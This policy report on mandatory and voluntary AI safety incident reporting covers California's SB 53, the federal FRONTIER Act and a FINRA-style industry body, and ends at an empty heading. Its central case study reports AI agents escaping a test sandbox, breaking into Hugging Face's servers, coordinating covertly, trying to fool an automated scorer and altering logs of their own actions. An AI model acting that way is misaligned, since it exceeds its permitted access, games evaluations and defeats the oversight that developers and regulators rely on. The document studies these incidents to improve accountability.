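# Designing bodies that coordinate safety reporting among competing AI developers

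## What AI developers report about safety today, and to whom

In AI safety reporting, companies that build AI models tell outsiders about the models' dangers and past failures. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. US laws usually identify them by whether they use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies run the tests, keep the logs and use each model internally before anyone else can, so they are the first to have evidence of how such models fail. They also compete with one another, and a company that reports a failure candidly can lose customers or be sued.

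Until recently, safety reporting by AI developers was almost entirely voluntary. Since the autumn of 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make parts of it compulsory, and the European Union's AI Act does the same for models on the European market. The United States has no federal equivalent. A company may therefore have to report the same event to several offices with different deadlines, or may not have to report it at all. In 2026, it became an active policy question whether a national body should collect these reports and how much it should leave to the companies.

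### Frameworks, model reports and incident reports

AI developers report on safety in three kinds of documents. A safety framework is a company's standing account of how it assesses and responds to severe risks, including which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company would then add. A model report, which companies usually call a system card or model card, is released with a new model and describes its capabilities, test results and safeguards. An incident report is a notice that a model has caused harm, escaped control, been stolen or otherwise failed in a way that matters for safety.

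Frameworks and model reports cover what a company has chosen to look for, on a schedule it largely controls. Incident reports follow unplanned events, so they are better at revealing what the company did not expect. This also means that the hard part of any reporting law is deciding which events must be reported.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to sort events into four stages by how far the danger has progressed. A hazard is a flaw in the system itself, and it becomes a situation once the flawed system interacts with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. For example, a security flaw in a sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which developers test risky models, is a hazard. Running a capable model in that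 sandbox makes it a situation. If the model gets out and an engineer happens to stop it before it affects anything outside, that is a near miss. If it breaks into another company's servers, that is a harm event. The paper counts only near misses and harm events as "incidents".

### Who must report what

California moved first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, with government bodies then checking the claims.

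The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover topics such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the law doesn't set the thresholds. Every frontier developer must publish a model report when it releases a new model, and the large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details,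 but must keep the full version for five years.

Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule", and they are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists the removal of that requirement among several late concessions, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

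Another of those concessions restricted some categories of reportable incident to events in which harm actually results. SB 53 as enacted recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury follows.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
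- The developer loses control of a model, and that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, the theft of a model's weights does not by itself require a report unless someone is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world.

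A developer must report a qualifying incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer sees an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be Cal OES. The form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. These reports are exempt from state public-records law. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

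A provision relevant to designing a national body lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated rule also satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty, even if the state receives no report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 aligned it with California's SB 53, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the act, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). In California, a disaster agency has roughly the same role. When both measures were still bills, New York's gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California's gave them 15 days, according to MultiState's *California's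 New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Developers' duties under the RAISE Act start on 1 January 2027.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, modeling it on the California and New York laws, KPMG reports. It adds an audit requirement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California supplies the transparency rules, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, so any gap in the definition exists in all three laws.

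The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them dates only from August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million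 in California.

The big developers have voluntarily agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

In December 2026 California's law is the only one of the three state laws to have been in force for most of a year, but the public can't see what reports the state has received. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which leads to the reporting portal, carried no figures in May 2026. The statute doesn't require a tally until January 2027. That tally will be anonymised and aggregated, and it need cover only the incident reports that Cal OES has reviewed, not the summaries on internal use. At a hearing on 10 August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear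 whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A tally of zero wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because the threshold for reporting is so high that a company could file no incident report for a year without breaking any rule.

### The Hugging Face breach

The hearing was about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of hacking exercises named ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages, got onto the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging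 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company, so a law that covers only released models would not have applied.

Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the chronology from the technical report that OpenAI issued on 26 August. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the intruders were its own agents, and said so publicly on 21 July. That first statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally,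 but didn't mention that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments for weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and the company missed the warnings or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of those episodes look like textbook near misses, but SB 53 gave OpenAI no clear duty to tell anyone about them.

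The law turned out to impose no clear duty to report the breach itself. At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar if more hesitant view in July. Three of the four categories require physical injury or catastrophic damage, and there was none. The fourth, deception, applies only if every element is met. The models had arguably deceived their developer, though the facts public in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide anything. The test was arguably not designed to provoke such behaviour, since OpenAI was measuring hacking skill inside a closed environment. The hardest element to meet was "materially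 increased catastrophic risk", because the break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties.

Investigators reported in late August that agents had put considerable effort into altering the records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. Whether the breach would then have met the definition is still debatable, given the catastrophic-risk element. But the evidence came from a voluntary inquiry five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, long past any 15-day deadline. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's complaint that, under the definition, a company doesn't have to send a report until it knows the answers the report is meant to produce.

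OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation after such a notice, nor do they require developers to routinely share the lessons with their competitors.

OpenAI voluntarily invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings and the terms of the investigation. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the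 attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's July statement had said they were looking for the answers to the test. The investigation therefore corrected OpenAI's own account, which a short, plain statement to a state agency would hardly have done.

The terms of the investigation were narrow, though. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the affair or its plans for repair. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement, although the investigators state that, except where they flagged it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Because there was so much data, they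 gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the public record contradicts them. Still, an inquiry that depends on a repeat invitation is a weak source of findings about the developer that issues it.

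Officials who wanted more information had to request it. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for further details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. California's attorney general opened an investigation and sued the company in November.

The same summer, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also got into other organisations' working systems without authorisation, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. Mission Local, which collected these cases, noted that SB 53 covered none of them. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers. GovAI lists how the public learned of the recent incidents, citing independent research as well as disclosures by AI firms, companies whose systems the agents had breached,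 and government evaluators, but the list does not include mandatory reporting.

California's government has since accepted that the reporting duty is too narrow. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend it to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, published in November, would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They are still proposals, and the 2025 definition remains in force because the legislature doesn't return until 7 December.

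### Seven choices in any reporting system

The breach exposed several separate faults. Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, which help to name those faults. The table lists their options for each dimension, with SB 53's incident reports as an example.

| Dimension | Options | SB 53's incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable for harm | Mostly learning, with fines for large developers that fail to report |
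| Who reports, and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Frontier developers must report and members of the public may; Cal OES receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, plus security breaches that injure someone |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events, plus some cases of deception before any harm |
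| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for lesser ones |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with anonymised totals once a year |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Cal OES reviews it and may pass it to other parts of government; no investigation need follow |

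The main problem with how SB 53 handled the Hugging Face breach is in the fourth row, where the threshold is injury or catastrophe. Lowering that threshold to include near misses would have covered the warning signs of May and June. It would not have fixed the problem in the last row, because Cal OES would have received a few more short statements but nobody would have had a duty to investigate the underlying incidents.

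The choices also limit one another, and most of them depend on the system's goal. A system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. If a voluntary system meant for learning sends its reports to an agency that can impose fines, the people who know most about a failure have a reason not to report it. Other industries have often dealt with this by running separate channels. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which is also a regulator, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

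OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood also separate learning from accountability. The investigators could study how the agents behaved in order to learn from it, but they could not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, which would be the first step in holding it accountable.

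## The case for a government agency that receives mandatory reports

OpenAI could set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation because no public body had the power to set them. People who want a government agency to receive safety reports begin their argument with this lack of public authority. They argue that only the state can compel every competitor to report, protect the reports it receives and act on a warning.

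Their argument for compulsion is mostly about competition. If one developer reports its failures and the others keep quiet, the candid company looks like the most dangerous in the industry, even if it is the most careful. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a technology summit in October that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to suffice, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by holding back while the others cooperate. If the law makes every company report, no company stands out for reporting. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already used this reasoning to call for legislation requiring independent monitors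 inside all AI companies.

Federal policy in December 2026 still rests largely on promises. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that consists mainly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force then told one official, Emil Michael, to establish ways of reporting incidents, Hashim and Irwin noted in October in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Congress has not passed a law to back the accord or the task force's instruction.

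In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). This is better evidence that technology companies can't police themselves than the Nvidia scandal Senator Elizabeth Warren has cited, which concerns chips reaching China and has little bearing on safety reporting.

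No company wants to send a rival an honest account of how a model escaped, because it may reveal how the company trains and tests its models. A government agency can restrict who reads the account. It can also order a company to stop, whereas METR and Redwood could only publish what they found.

### How a report would travel under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create such an office on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as co-sponsors. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into tiers by size, and developers in each tier also have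 the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A model report with each release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use |
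| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the government licenses |

California's "large" tier depends on annual revenue of $500 million, so a laboratory that spends billions before it sells much can stay out of it. The FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory. However, the agency may raise the Act's thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the thresholds.

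Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The Under Secretary would also write the rules, keep the registry and license the private assessors.

The bill uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. The other two, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, stay much as they are in California. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

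With this change, the law would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents left a sealed environment and broke into another company's servers, which is loss of control on any ordinary reading, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. The breach would have counted even though the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, because the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

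A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and could amend the report later. This partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's complaint about California, where a company need not report until it knows the answers. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

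A 72-hour reporting deadline would have changed little in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI went public the day after it identified its own agents. No reporting deadline could have made OpenAI notice sooner, since the time limit starts only when the company learns of an incident. But if the Reuters account of the German website incident is right, OpenAI kept that incident to itself for weeks, and the 72 hours would have run out long before the press found it.

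The report would be short. It would give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved, and anything else the Under Secretary requires by regulation. The first three items would give engineers little to learn from, so the report's usefulness to them would depend on what else the Under Secretary requires.

The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, though a report wouldn't automatically lead to an investigation. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. The developer would have to give its assessor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose confidentiality rules, but the assessor would have to disclose any material limit on what it was allowed to see. The assessor would send its findings to the government and the developer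 at the same time. METR and Redwood, by contrast, worked on terms that OpenAI set.

After the assessor reports, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections. The assessor then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original findings, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the assessor's judgement.

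This process can end without the developer fixing anything. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and unlike California's they also apply to smaller frontier developers. But the penalty clause for assessments covers refusing access or failing to respond, so it doesn't cover a developer that answers on time but declines to make the recommended change. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private assessors and supports the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent.

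The July text does provide for an emergency order. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. It can then go to a federal court in Washington. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

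The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have justified an order from the Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. A break-in with limited damage could be evidence of such a risk, but on the public facts the Secretary would have struggled to defend the order at a hearing. The agency would therefore have had a report and perhaps an assessment, but could have done little with them if OpenAI had disagreed about the remedy.

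Alejandro Ortega's 2025 proposal for an incident regime against threats to national security would supply the missing power. Before deploying a system, a developer writes a case that the system poses no unacceptable threat. If an incident occurs, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours. The agency investigates and can require changes to the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega models these parts on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. The scheme covers deployed systems, so it would have to be broadened to include models that exist only inside a company.

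The FRONTIER Act gives large developers two duties that apply whether or not an incident has occurred. First, they must file a yearly disclosure statement that names their owners and a responsible contact. Developing, releasing or operating a frontier model without filing one carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. The resulting registry is modest, but the agency can use it to see which companies owe it reports. Second, they must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks, and must publish a redacted version of the result. Since the Under Secretary would set minimum contents for those frameworks, a company couldn't pass its audit by promising very little.

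### The November revision and the rival bills

Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July text would have stopped states from adding their own frontier-safety duties, while the revision would keep more protective state laws, creating what Trahan's summary calls "a federal floor". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors. If the rest of the bill stays as it was, developers would have to cover that risk in their frameworks and in the quarterly summaries they send about models used internally. Those summaries could become the agency's main evidence of how much AI research a company has handed over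 to AI.

Because of the revision, the bill has lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, at least for now. He is still talking with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Other members of Congress have written narrower bills. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and activity (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Reports would reportedly be due to the Commerce Department within seven days and to Congress within 48 hours. The seven-day deadline is longer than the FRONTIER Act's but about half as long as California's. Notifying Congress would also keep an agency from quietly ignoring a warning.

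Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties. The breach fell outside the bill on both counts. Such exclusions do more damage than a slow deadline because they let companies avoid reporting an incident at all.

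Two stronger bills rely less on developers to volunteer bad news. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require private assessors to examine an advanced model and the government to approve it before a company releases it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current proposals, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

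An approval requirement gives a company a reason to hand over evidence, since it can't sell the model otherwise, but that reason weakens once the model is on the market and doesn't apply to a model the company uses only internally. Resident evaluators don't rely on the company to hand over evidence, so they might have noticed OpenAI's models breaking out of test environments in the weeks before the breach, even if no one at the company thought the events worth reporting. But a large developer runs so many agents at once that evaluators could miss a great deal, so incident reports would still be useful to them.

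Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a similar arrangement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, an outline he published on 30 November includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access", mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and government authority to block unsafe models. In these respects, a company that the FRONTIER Act would regulate is asking for more intrusion than the Act contains. That weakens the claim that developers would never accept a compulsory system, although endorsing an outline is easier than endorsing a bill.

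A reporting duty alone may be the most likely of these measures to become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks majorities of that size might exist for mandatory incident reporting to Congress but doubts they exist for a strong general AI law. Congress could therefore end up requiring reports without giving anyone much power to act on them.

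### Staff, money and expertise

Critics who share the FRONTIER Act's aims complain most that it provides little for the office that would implement it. The July text creates the Under Secretary in a single definition. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts this with the June draft, which had a full section establishing the responsible agency, wider authority to charge fees and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. That agency was CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing office for testing advanced models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. It charges large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost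 of the registry.

The office would have considerable work to do within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing assessors and criteria for what counts as a substantial change to a model, and the office would need a secure channel for incident reports. CAISI is not an obvious source of help, since it recently lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. In discussing a proposal that relies on CAISI to check new models, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes the general point that the requirement binds only in proportion to the agency's capacity.

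Supporters reasonably reply that the agency wouldn't need a large staff, because the United States has only about five frontier laboratories and, under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire the assessors who do most of the technical work. But somebody in government still has to understand what the assessors send. Even METR and Redwood relied on AI agents to get through OpenAI's transcripts. An office that couldn't check work of that kind would have to trust the assessors' conclusions, and an emergency order based on them would be hard to defend at a hearing.

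The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are few laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. It would need more public money at the start, but it would keep the expertise with the officials who have to use it.

This shows that a reporting law with strict requirements can still be weak in practice. Even the June draft only authorised $100 million, and Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. But Congress could restore the June provisions, so none of this shows that a government agency is the wrong body to receive reports.

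### Secrecy

Developers worry that reports will expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an incident. To address this, the FRONTIER Act sets up a confidential reporting channel and lets only officials with a specific need see the submissions. Companies may redact the documents they publish. The bill also exempts the private assessors' reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records.

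Its section on incident reports has no such exemption. The general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would protect much of their content, but the agency might have to defend each refusal. California exempts its incident reports outright, and Congress could do the same by adding a sentence. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, which would spread sensitive material across more offices. Removing that option would involve a trade-off, since they could enforce the law if a federal administration chose not to.

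The opposite complaint is that the system would be too closed. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the July bill, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the OpenAI breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, however, a report of such a breach would go into a confidential channel. Congress and the President would get anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2028.

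The reporting section also doesn't require the agency to warn other developers, an omission GovAI criticised in the EU's rules. If one company's models find a way out of a widely used sandbox, its competitors may be running the same software, and an agency that keeps the report to itself does nothing to protect them. The agency could preserve confidentiality by issuing a technical warning that doesn't name the company or describe its model. The July text leaves the Under Secretary to decide whether to issue one.

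### Near misses

The FRONTIER Act's main improvement on the state laws is that it counts loss of control as an incident in itself, which brings in many near misses. But a developer still has nothing to report if it finds a hole in its sandbox before any model uses it, or if its filters barely stop a user from getting help with a biological weapon. Deception still counts only under California's conditions, including the increase in catastrophic risk that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to show.

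The episodes before the Hugging Face breach are hard to classify. In some, models broke out of test environments, and it isn't clear whether a model that leaves its sandbox but stays on the company's own network is out of control. Companies and the agency could disagree about this for years. The Under Secretary could ask for more detail in each report, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the official's rule-making authority as narrow, and the July text does not expressly let the official add new kinds of incident.

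A defender of the bill can answer that companies facing fines need a clear rule about what to report, and that an agency with a small staff could be overwhelmed by reports of every odd thing a model did in testing. The defender can add that other requirements cover what incident reports miss, because large developers must summarise the risks of internal use every three months and very large ones must open their records to an assessor at least twice a year.

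The assessor is the more convincing part of that answer. A quarterly summary gives the developer's own opinion of its risks, and OpenAI's might well have left out the warnings it missed or failed to act on in the summer of 2026. An assessor with access to the logs could have found those warnings, though possibly months later. Employees would have known about them sooner, but none of the bill's nine sections protects a worker who goes directly to the agency. Obernolte has put whistleblower protection in a separate bill.

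## The case for a body run by the developers, with or without a government supervisor

The FRONTIER Act would send reports to an office with little staff, and the official in charge might have no power to add new kinds of incident to the list. Supporters think a body run by the developers would avoid both problems. Developers already employ most of the people who can tell a dangerous escape from an odd test result, and they can afford to hire more. A private body can change a rule in months, whereas only the legislature can change California's narrow definition of an incident.

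In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that much of what a regulator needs to know about a model is either a trade secret or tacit, meaning that insiders know it from experience and nobody has written it down. An outsider with full access to the records could still misread them. Thomas also shares Schiff's view that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. He therefore argues that the rules must bind every developer, but he would have the developers help write them.

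Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages through special pay, industry fees and a faster way of making rules. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes this but doubts that Congress ever would, since a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act included a special pay provision, but it has since been dropped, which so far supports Thomas's doubt.

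A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. It is "supervised" if a government agency must approve its rules and can overrule it. Most of the 2026 proposals are for a supervised body, but three developers are now planning one without a supervisor.

### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises it. Brokerage firms must join FINRA to deal in securities with the public, and no rival body offers softer rules. FINRA had more than 3,300 member firms in 2022, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. Thomas notes that industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is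 almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA drafts its own rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A wholesale revision goes out for public comment first and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete from them, though it rarely does.

One of these rules, Rule 4530, requires firms to report certain events, such as a customer's written allegation of theft, within 30 days of when they knew or should have known of them. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would start only when a developer learns the relevant facts. Under wording like FINRA's, OpenAI's time limit might have started before its monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, because a more attentive company would have noticed sooner.

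FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC inspects FINRA in turn. GAO found that the SEC opened 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, on matters such as conflicts of interest and the transparency of FINRA's governance. The SEC also re-checks some of FINRA's examinations of individual firms, for example when its own examiners find a problem at a broker that FINRA seems to have missed. In fiscal 2023 the SEC had no findings above the level it treats as significant for follow-up. Outsiders can't tell whether FINRA was doing its job well or the SEC was being lenient, because GAO left the specific findings out of its public report after the SEC deemed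 them sensitive.

Su (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes a trade-off between the efficiency of self-regulatory bodies and the risk that they abuse their delegated authority to benefit the industry. Congress hasn't resolved this trade-off even for finance. At a House hearing in March, members debated whether to fold FINRA into the SEC (Longo, 2026, *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*).

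### Thomas's design for AI

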